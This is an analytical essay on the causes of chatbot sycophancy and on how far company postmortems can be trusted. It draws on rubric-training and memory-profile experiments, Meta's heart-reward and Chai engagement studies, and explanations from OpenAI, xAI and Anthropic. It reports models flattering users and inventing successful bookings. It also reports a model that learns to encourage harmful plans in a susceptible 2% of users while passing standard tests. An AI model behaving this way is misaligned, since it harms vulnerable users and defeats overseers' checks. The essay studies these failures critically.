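Companies increasingly replace human judges with a language model that scores responses against a rubric, a written description of a good response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether an innocent-sounding rubric could encourage sycophancy. They picked 20 values, such as empathy, courtesy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophantic responses anyway. The one for social harmony, for example, favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

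For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, and those trained on the opposites 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average difference grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, so longer training might have widened it further.

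A copy trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.89%. The supportive rubrics therefore added only about 2 points to an already high rate, so they were at most a contributing cause. The researchers had also deliberately chosen values likely to produce the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. They used a single small model, so the figure can't be applied to a commercial chatbot.

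The experiment matters to the dispute because a company could write such a rubric out of kindness alone. OpenAI said that one aim of its April 2025 update was to make ChatGPT's personality more intuitive. A team that wanted a friendlier chatbot and never looked at how often users returned could write "validate the user's feelings" into its instructions and get a model that also validated the user's mistakes.

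### What a user profile adds

Memory changes a model's behaviour without further training. To measure this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages designed to get a chatbot to approve something it shouldn't. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote each message in the voice of one of 953 invented people. In one, a school student has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic, has three days left and asks whether the approach is right.

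They gave these messages to 14 models from five companies. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from about 28% to about 46%.

A profile of somebody else made no clear difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the effect. The effect of the right profile fell to 3.87 points when about 24,000 words of technical questions and answers separated it from the message. Personal conversation without a profile also raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it came from a different person.

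OpenAI remarked that memory can worsen sycophancy but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. These results go further, but they probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the invented people express their views more clearly than real users, the messages exploit their weak spots, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. Jain and colleagues (2026), whom the Meta researchers cite, studied real users' conversations and also found that memory profiles often increased agreement.

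The differences between models were larger than the average effect of the profile. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst. All four Claude models were below 3%. A Claude model wrote the messages, which may have made it easier for other Claude models to recognise them as traps, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide range.

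### Meta's stake in the answer

The researchers did this work at Meta, which trains chatbots and has an interest in how much blame falls on human feedback. Three of them had helped build Community Alignment, the dataset that came out best. Their advice to recruit more representative annotators amounts to recommending that dataset's approach.

The study is still worth taking seriously. The researchers published their code, and two other graders confirmed that people preferred the more agreeable response in all three datasets. The researchers also reported unfavorable results for Meta's own models. With a matched profile, Llama 3.1 70B agreed inappropriately about 43% of the time, up from 29%.

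The more important limit is that none of the three experiments examines training on live reactions or choosing models by usage, both of which other Meta researchers have described using. The study can show that sycophancy has causes other than the pursuit of engagement, but it cannot rule out engagement as a cause in any company's product.

### What this does to the three accounts

Finding that a chatbot is sycophantic should barely change anyone's view of its maker's motives. Suppose 90% of developers who ignore usage would release a measurably sycophantic model, and 99% of those who try to increase it would. After sycophancy is found in a model, the odds that its developer was trying to increase usage are then only a tenth higher than before (0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1).

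The amount of sycophancy is more informative. Some companies have brought inappropriate agreement close to zero on a difficult test, so a rate near 50% in 2026 is avoidable. Such a rate suggests that the developer gave the problem low priority, but it doesn't show why.

The training-error account gains the most, because there is now good support for its central claim that methods meant to make a model helpful can make it flattering. But ordinary preference training explains a steady background of sycophancy better than a sudden jump, so OpenAI still needs the particular changes it made in April 2025 to explain why that update was so much worse. The mathematics also suggests that leaving a model moderately sycophantic makes such a jump more likely, since a bad reward does far more damage to a model that already agrees too often. If GPT-4o was in that position before the update, part of the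 mistake came before the thumbs signal.

The selection account requires candidate models that flatter to different degrees, and preference training produces them when the data and rubrics vary. These experiments don't show whether users return more often to the more flattering models.

Critics who suspect commercial pressure can no longer rely on the flattery itself as evidence. They have to show that a company chose its annotators, rubrics or memory settings for their effect on usage, or kept them for that reason after learning that they increased sycophancy. Memory will be the hardest of these to judge, because a company could have both good and bad reasons for it. It makes a chatbot more useful, but it also gives people a reason not to switch to a competitor's chatbot, which would start with no information about them.

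## What happens when models are trained on live user reactions

A paid rater usually follows written guidelines to compare two replies to somebody else's message and has nothing at stake in the answer, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up is rating a reply about their own marriage, essay or business plan. Companies like these clicks because they are free and come from the people who use the product.

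Training on live user reactions can also teach a model to please different people in different ways. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described this danger five months before OpenAI's April 2025 update. A model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so training on ratings can only favour replies that please raters on average. But a user's messages are in the conversation, so training on users' clicks can teach the model to adapt its replies to the person it is talking to.

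Users may also judge differently when the question matters to them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded preference datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena, where visitors judged answers to their own questions. These visitors' preference for the more agreeable reply grew from 7.8 points on low-stakes messages to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. Among the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, who were only playing the part of users, the preference shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

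### Hearts as a reward

The most direct evidence from a real product is a Meta experiment in which Han and colleagues rewarded a model for replies that were likely to get a heart reaction. Users of Meta's assistant put hearts on only about 0.1% of its messages, often to end a chat warmly. The researchers trained a small model on a million past replies to predict these hearts. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, in which predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside helpfulness and safety.

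Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The larger gain was about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores also slipped. In their introduction, the researchers say they achieved the gain in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

The training mostly changed the tone of replies, which became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The predictor also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users seldom send a heart after one. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate.

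Training on hearts had the odd side effect of making the model say goodbye more often. In the past data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The word appeared in 0.72% of replies from the version trained without hearts, 2.0% from the version that gave hearts a lower weight and 2.8% from the one that gave them a higher weight. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it answered that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

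This counts against the view that training on approval is a disguised way of prolonging conversations. OpenAI's tone team reportedly complained that HH, a version of GPT-4o, was too eager to keep the conversation going, but Meta's results give no reason to expect an approval reward to cause that. A thumbs reward might not have the same effect as hearts, especially with different users. Still, if the complaint was accurate, something other than the thumbs signal may have taught HH to prolong conversations, and OpenAI has not said what.

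### Training for engagement in the open

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) said openly that they wanted to make the company's chatbots more engaging so that more users would stay. Their chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one the user saw. The researchers trained this reward model on users' behaviour instead of hiring raters.

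The researchers report conversations up to 70% longer and an increase of more than 30% in the share of users who stayed. In a 30-day trial with new users, they compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different, with having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of replies regenerated | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
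|---|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply instead of asking for another | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Training on predictions of whether people would keep talking produced the longest conversations. Training on predictions of whether they would accept the reply barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points, so this ratio is rough. Accepting a reply is closer to approval than to engagement. A company that wants people to return may therefore do better by training on approval than on conversation length, and its engineers could then truthfully say they had never rewarded long conversations.

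The trial did not measure flattery, and its users came for entertainment, so they may have returned for better stories. Parts of the paper are also unfinished, with an "X" in place of some numbers. Usage also changed for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot said. For example, delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%.

Three years later, Nie and colleagues described a much larger effort at Meta with the same stated aim. Between July 2024 and April 2025, the company released eight new versions of the model behind its social chatbots. Seven increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

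Users' reactions played only a small part in this. The researchers found them noisy and used only two to help choose training examples: whether a user carried on within ten minutes and whether they clicked thumbs-up. The main reward came from trained annotators, whom Meta asked to rank replies by how engaging they were. Paid raters can serve a commercial goal if a company instructs them to, so a company that says it trains on expert judgement still has to explain what it asked the experts to judge.

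Rewarding continued conversation carries a particular risk for people who are losing touch with reality. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of research on delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions or told them they had found something of grand significance. People deep in a delusion may talk for longer whatever the chatbot says, but training a model to keep people talking would reward these replies even if they didn't cause the longer conversations.

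### Flattery and the wish to return

Chai's researchers measured whether people returned to the chatbot, but not whether it flattered them. Cheng and colleagues studied flattery without measuring whether people returned, and published their work in *Science* in March 2026. They added a third experiment to the two in their October 2025 preprint, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

In the new experiment, 801 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. Some believed a person had written it, and others believed an AI had. People rated the advice more highly when they thought it came from a person, but the flattering reply swayed them just as much whoever they thought had written it. Across the three experiments, participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in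 quality and were more willing to return to the same source.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of some replies. They found that endorsing people's behaviour made them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, but a warm, human-like manner did not. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. A model can become more cheerful without doing the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured, so an investigator would have to test separately whether it endorses users' behaviour.

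The researchers concede that they had no neutral reply for comparison, partly because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. They also write that the feature that causes harm "also drives engagement". That claim goes further than their evidence, which is about what people said they would do. No published trial from Meta or Chai measured both how much a chatbot flattered its users and whether those users came back.

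### When only two per cent are susceptible

Williams and colleagues examined a more selective kind of harm. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate users who gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained Llama on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings to error messages, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, people told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

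Not all real people would reward such a reply, so the researchers made most of the simulated therapy users independent-minded and only a few easily led. Even when just 2% were easily led, the model learned to identify them from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else proper advice.

When 2% of users were susceptible, standard published tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem; the trained model scored no worse than the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model before training often helped but could backfire. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and began to talk users out of booking.

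All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit a susceptible minority when the ratings reward it. It does not show that any company's chatbot has done so, or what OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

### How a rising average hides the harm

Some arithmetic shows why so small a group can matter. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, and that a careful reply earns a thumbs-up from 60% of people whether or not they are susceptible. A reply that encourages a harmful plan earns one from 90% of susceptible users but from only 20% of the others. If the model gives the harmful reply to everyone, average approval changes by

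0.02 × 30 − 0.98 × 40 = −38.6 percentage points,

and training will soon eliminate it. If the model gives it only to susceptible users, the change is

0.02 × 30 = +0.6 percentage points.

The gain in approval is small, but the model loses no approval elsewhere to offset it. Anything that helps the model tell users apart, such as a long conversation or a memory of earlier conversations, makes this selective behaviour easier to learn.

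Now suppose that the same update also improves ordinary answers, so that approval among the other 98% rises from 60% to 62%. Overall approval is then

0.98 × 62% + 0.02 × 90% ≈ 62.6%,

up from 60%, and the A/B test looks like a success. If the susceptible users had instead hated the new replies, and only 10% of them had approved, the average would still have risen, to about 61%.

A company could find the unhappy users by breaking its figures down by group, but it would miss users who are harmed yet content, because their group would show the biggest improvement. To find them, it would have to read conversations or learn what happened to people afterwards. A random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of missing a group that accounts for 2% of all conversations, and rarer harms are much easier to miss. Anderson and colleagues add that some harms, such as growing reliance or hardening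 beliefs, build up over many small nudges, so someone checking replies one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

Research on a real product suggests that people at risk often approve of the chatbot's responses. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which the user left moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

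In some of the conversations, Claude answered elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Other users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted sending them. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

These are mostly measures of potential harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, but the findings are not favourable to the company. Thumbs ratings were misleading as a warning of this kind of harm, because they tended to be more favourable where the potential for harm was greater. Paid raters' preferences would not have been a complete safeguard either. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless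 replies, and it sometimes favoured the riskier reply.

### What developers could have known in April 2025

Much of the best evidence came too late for OpenAI to consider before it launched HH. Meta's experiment with hearts appeared in May 2025, the first version of the study by Cheng and colleagues in October, and the analysis of Claude conversations in January 2026.

A developer could already have read the 2023 Anthropic study showing that raters sometimes reward agreement, and Chai's evidence that choosing replies based on users' reactions increases retention. Williams and colleagues gave the closest warning, using thumbs-up clicks as their example of risky feedback. In one of their settings, a model trained on such clicks came to agree with even the most extreme political views. This makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen that rewarding thumbs-up clicks might lead to sycophancy.

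The warning did not fully match what happened. Williams and colleagues were mainly worried about harm to a few people that everyone else would miss, whereas HH flattered people so widely that users noticed within days. A general sycophancy test is much better at catching widespread flattery than flattery aimed at 2% of users. OpenAI would therefore have a weak defence of this launch if it argued that running a standard test might not have helped because such tests missed the harm in the simulations.

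Published research helps to establish negligence, because a careful developer would have kept up with it, but it suggests recklessness only if the people who approved the launch knew about it.

Meta is in a different position because its own staff ran the experiment with hearts. Han and colleagues wrote that "friendliness hacks" such as the repeated goodbyes put a hard limit on how far they would push the heart reward. Since mid-2025, it has been hard for Meta to claim surprise at such side effects in a chatbot trained this way.

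### Motive and the choice of signal

In Chai's paper and Meta's account of its social chatbots, the researchers say they were pursuing engagement, so there is little dispute about motive. The open question about those products is how much harm the training did. OpenAI accepts that training GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made its flattery worse, and the dispute is about why the company used those ratings.

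Companies have good reasons to train on live user reactions that have nothing to do with growth. Users can spot failures that a rater working from guidelines would miss, and their feedback costs nothing to collect. But Han and colleagues are unusually frank about how approval and engagement can mix. One reason they chose hearts over thumbs-up clicks was that hearts better predicted long-term satisfaction, which they judged partly by whether users stayed. The model was rewarded for approval, but user retention influenced which form of approval the researchers chose.

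OpenAI has not published a similar account of why it chose thumbs ratings. If its engineers chose them because people who clicked thumbs-up came back more often, there would be little difference between training on approval and training on engagement. Even then, the engineers might have sincerely believed that users who returned were satisfied, as Han and colleagues did. If they chose the ratings because a thumbs-down reliably marked a bad answer, the training-error explanation would be stronger.

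*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of openly published training pipelines, traces sycophancy mainly to pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. It also argues that explaining sycophancy by preference training tends to place blame on users' tastes instead of developers' decisions, although developers gain from the extra engagement and users bear most of the risk. That argument applies even more strongly to live reactions. Someone who gave ChatGPT a thumbs-up for a kind word was rating one reply. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI decided to turn such clicks into a reward and chose how much weight to give it.

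## How far a company's own explanation can be trusted

A company that had knowingly tolerated a flattering model would probably blame a training mistake, just as a company that had really made one would, so the explanation alone is weak evidence. Details deserve more trust, especially if outsiders can check them or the company would have preferred not to disclose them. OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o are easier to judge when compared with explanations of other failures, where companies had different interests to protect.

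### Grok and the instruction to be engaging

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic replies on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company's founder, Elon Musk, had promoted an improved Grok a few days earlier. After the posts, he wrote that Grok had been too compliant and "too eager to please", which makes the episode similar to sycophancy.

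xAI apologised that Friday. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it blamed an update containing "deprecated code", meaning old code that developers should no longer use. This code had made Grok susceptible to whatever users had already posted, extremist views included. xAI said that the update was active for 16 hours and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

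xAI also published the instructions it blamed, in a passage that Willison reproduced. One line told Grok to tell it like it is and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI said it had identified these lines through "multiple ablations and experiments", and that they led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases "in order to make the response engaging to the user" and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

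So xAI itself named the attempt to be engaging as a cause. This is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it looks, because "engaging" in an instruction describes a way of writing. It doesn't show that xAI measured how Grok's replies affected use of X, or that such figures influenced the wording. A social network has an obvious interest in lively replies, but xAI did not discuss it in its explanation.

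Calling the code deprecated also doesn't explain why it was written, which is the main question. The accidental return of old code explains only why the lines were active on 8 July. Somebody at xAI wrote them, presumably because they wanted Grok to sound like that, but xAI did not say who or why.

It also gave no figures from its ablations. Those figures would have helped identify the fault, because the three lines suggest different ones. If the line about political correctness caused nearly all the damage, the wish to be engaging mattered little. If the lines were harmless individually but dangerous together, the failure would resemble the one OpenAI described in May 2025.

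### Anthropic's denial and its trade-off

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. An obvious suspicion was that Anthropic was saving computing power by quietly serving worse answers at busy times. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from 17 September, addresses this directly. The company wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and blamed three bugs:

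- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers, the figure reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- Another change that week exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips. As a result, Claude sometimes failed to consider the most probable next word.

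This is far more technical detail than OpenAI gave about GPT-4o. Anthropic published some of the code and conceded that its evaluations had missed the problem. It also disclosed that about 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), provides a small independent check on the dates. An entry from 12 September reports that one of the faults also affected an older model, Opus 3, and the postmortem gives the same date for that model's fix.

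But each bug was linked to an effort to save time or computing power. The stray characters came from an optimisation meant to speed up the model. The compiler fault was in a shortcut for finding the most likely words approximately, which Anthropic used because it was much faster than the exact method. The change that made the first bug much worse was part of managing load. Anthropic could truthfully deny lowering quality on purpose and still have lowered it by accident while trying to serve people more efficiently.

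A company's incentives influence where its accidents happen. A company that works hard to win users' approval will make more of its mistakes in that work, just as one that works hard on speed will have more bugs in its speed-ups.

Anthropic replaced the shortcut with the exact method and said that it accepted the small loss of efficiency because quality was "non-negotiable". It had also just found that the exact method slowed things down much less than it once had. The decision therefore shows little about what the company would do if maintaining quality required a large loss of efficiency.

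In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again gave three causes for a second round of complaints, and this time one of them was a deliberate decision. On 4 March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering. Its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" but much shorter waits. It announced the change to users in the product, and they could switch back, but most kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

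In the same post, Anthropic writes, "We never intentionally degrade our models". This is defensible if "models" means only the models themselves, since Anthropic had changed a setting, but someone who stopped reading there would misunderstand what happened. Anthropic cited users' waiting times and usage limits as its reasons for lowering the setting. Less reasoning also takes less computing power, a saving Anthropic doesn't discuss in the post. That saving may have played no part in the decision, but an outsider can't tell.

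Another of the causes was an instruction Anthropic had added to Claude Code that, among other things, kept most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had revealed no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a real ablation, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. They used a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the added instruction lowered performance by 3%. The equivalent test for GPT-4o, retraining it without one of its reward signals, would have cost far more. An ablation also depends on the tests used with it, since the original tests had not detected the harm.

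### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) appeared exactly a year after the company's first post on GPT-4o. It discusses why OpenAI's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted this, so the post helps show what the company discloses when it has little to protect.

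OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblins, or about 78 times as many goblins per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The company then examined training by comparing responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for the responses with creatures. OpenAI does not say how many datasets it examined, but that percentage requires at least 21. If there were 21 and they were independent, a result at least that high would occur by chance only about once in 75 times.

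The goblins also appeared in responses to users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI says this happened because it reused its models' responses as examples in later training, so a habit learned under one personality ended up in the others.

This is good evidence that a reward meant to teach one thing can teach another, and that the result can spread well beyond its source. It also suggests that a flaw can survive several releases without the company being content with it. Goblins became more common again in GPT-5.5, after OpenAI had withdrawn Nerdy, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The flattery that Altman noticed in "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates could have lasted for an equally ordinary reason.

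Even here, OpenAI's explanation is incomplete. The company reports no experiment retraining a model without the Nerdy reward. It did remove that reward and filter the training data, so its next models will be a rough test of its explanation. It also doesn't discuss why it offers personalities at all, which presumably has something to do with attracting users.

The same audit would work for flattery. OpenAI could take pairs of responses to the same message, one flattering and one frank, and report how often the thumbs reward scored the flattering one higher. It published that kind of figure for goblins but not for GPT-4o. There are innocent reasons for this, including that flattery is harder to identify than a mention of goblins. OpenAI also had months to study the goblins but wrote its longer post on GPT-4o within about a week, and it says that the goblin investigation produced new tools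 for auditing models. These are good reasons for not having published a figure for flattery in May 2025, but they are much weaker now if OpenAI kept the old reward model.

Outsiders could check some of each company's story, but usually the less important part.

| Explanation | What an outsider could check | What rested on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| xAI on Grok, July 2025 | Roughly how a model behaves when given the three quoted lines | That old code had brought them back; the results of the ablations |
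| Anthropic on Claude, September 2025 | The compiler fault, with the right chips; the dates, against complaints and the status log | The share of requests affected; that demand never led it to cut quality |
| Anthropic on Claude Code, April 2026 | The change to the default setting; the wording of the harmful instruction | The test results before and after; whether saving computing power was a motive |
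| OpenAI on goblins, April 2026 | How often its models mention goblins | Which reward favoured them; how many came from Nerdy |

In every case the symptom was easier to check than the decision behind it.

### What annual reports reveal about corporate excuses

For more than 40 years, management researchers have studied how companies explain their results. Bettman and Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Board Room*, examined letters to shareholders and found that managers tend to take credit for good results and blame bad ones on outside circumstances. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, found the same general pattern in 208 reports from Singapore.

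Managers may write this way because they want to look good, or because they believe what they write. People plan for success, so they see it as the result of their plans, but when they fail they look for whatever got in the way. The data from 1983 do not show which explanation is right. Tsang found strong support for the second and connects this finding with evidence that East Asians pay more attention to circumstances when they explain events. Other studies have supported one explanation or the other.

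If managers can sincerely give a skewed explanation, engineers can too. A team that set out to build a more helpful chatbot will naturally look for what interfered with its plan, such as a badly weighted reward. It may never ask whether choosing models by how often users return was itself a bad plan.

The AI companies don't fit the simplest version of this pattern, because they mostly blamed themselves. A 1984 study by Salancik and Meindl suggests why that can also be self-serving. They compared the reasons chief executives gave in 18 years of annual reports at firms with stable and unstable performance. Managers of the unstable firms claimed responsibility more often, for bad results as well as good, and seemed reluctant to blame events beyond their control. When they did blame such events, they also announced executive changes. The researchers concluded that these managers lacked real control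 and wanted to appear to have it.

Accepting blame can serve a company's interests. "We weighted a signal badly and have fixed it" reassures customers and investors because it suggests that the problem is over and the company is in control, whereas "Our way of choosing models favours flattery" would lead them to expect more of the same. OpenAI therefore deserves more credit for disclosing its testers' doubts than for taking the blame.

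This research has limits as a guide to AI companies. It studied annual reports, which explain financial results to shareholders, whereas a postmortem explains a faulty product to its users. The researchers classified managers' explanations without an independent record of what had caused the results, so they could not tell how often the explanations were false. Salancik and Meindl also report that firms using these strategies later performed better, but that may be because managers who expected a recovery were more willing to accept blame.

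### Why a true cause can be incomplete

"The reward was misweighted" can be perfectly true without explaining why someone chose that weighting or why the company kept it.

Two companies could have chatbots that flatter people because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a weight of 0.4 in training. At the first, an engineer chose 0.4 because a thumbs-down reliably marked bad answers, and nobody considered flattery. At the second, an engineer tried both 0.2 and 0.4. The tone team warned that the 0.4 version flattered people, but managers kept it because more users returned to it. At both companies, retraining at 0.2 removes the flattery, so both could truthfully publish the same postmortem with the same ablation.

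An ablation can therefore establish the technical cause but not the motive. To tell these companies apart, an outsider would need to know which alternatives each one considered, what it knew about them at the time, and why it chose the one it did.

By that standard, the most useful passage in any of these explanations is Anthropic's account of the lower reasoning setting. The company said what it chose, what its tests had shown beforehand, what it hoped to gain for users and why it changed its mind. OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o included only some of this information. xAI explained how its instructions became active but not why they existed.

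### What a checkable postmortem would contain

Publishing more would help, but the company would still be choosing what to publish. An outside reviewer can see material that the public can't. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of that report and describes itself as relatively lightweight.

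Even preparing records for an outsider can reveal cases that a company missed. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and reported three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff who were gathering material for METR then found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

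The terms of such a review also matter. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, although it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also had extensive non-public data this time. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

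A postmortem on a flattering chatbot would be checkable if it contained:

- Ablations. The company should report how often the full version flattered people and how often it did so with each suspected cause removed, and should publish the test messages. With three suspects, this takes four versions of the model. Testing every combination would take eight. If retraining the full model costs too much, a smaller one would still be informative.
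- Launch criteria. These should be the ones in force before the A/B test, with a date, including which measures counted, what result the model needed and who could stop the launch. A company that writes down its criteria afterwards can fit them to whatever it did.
- The A/B figures. The company should give every measure that the people making the decision saw, along with the length of the test, the margin of error and separate results for the heaviest users. It could protect commercial secrets by publishing only the differences between the old version and the new one.
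- Dissent and how managers overruled it. The company should say how many people objected, when, and in what words, and what reason they got for going ahead. It can leave out their names. Without this, the best evidence will usually be leaks or documents that a court forces the company to produce.
- Outside review. Someone independent should read the underlying records, including the messages about the launch, and be free to say whether the company removed anything that mattered.

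## What outsiders can test without inside access

Few companies publish such complete postmortems, so outsiders mostly work from what they can see, including the chatbots themselves, release notes, leaked instructions and what a company does after admitting a flaw. Political scientists face the same problem when they study decisions made in private. They use a method called process tracing, in which they look for evidence they would expect under one explanation but not under its rivals.

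### Weighing a clue

The weight of a clue depends on how likely it is under each explanation. In the language of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if the claim is true ÷ chance of the clue if it is false).

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2, that a company kept a flaw because it raised usage. The investigator then finds that the company's chatbot pleads with people not to leave. If 60% of companies that keep flaws to raise usage have such a chatbot, and 20% of other companies do, this finding triples the odds to 3 to 2, a 60% chance. If such chatbots were equally common in both groups, the finding would not be evidence of motive, however unpleasant the pleading looked.

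In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts clues into four tests, building on categories from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The percentages below are invented to show how the tests differ.

| Test | Chance of the clue if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Finding the clue multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
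| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

If the claim is that managers released a flattering model because it raised usage, a company-wide growth target is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, since most companies have one. Whether the managers saw usage figures before the release is a hoop test. If they didn't, the claim fails, but many managers without this motive see such figures too. The claim passes this test for OpenAI, which says it normally looks at usage patterns in A/B tests, but it would pass for almost any large developer. A message telling staff to keep the praise because it brings people back would be smoking-gun evidence. Outsiders rarely see such messages even when they exist, so the lack of one hardly helps the company. Doubly decisive evidence would have to come from a full record of why the managers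 chose the model, which outsiders almost never get.

A striking clue is easy to overrate. Collier takes his examples from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears from its stable and the dog does nothing in the night. The dog's silence suggests that it knew the intruder, but Collier counts this famous clue as only a "straw in the wind", meaning weak evidence.

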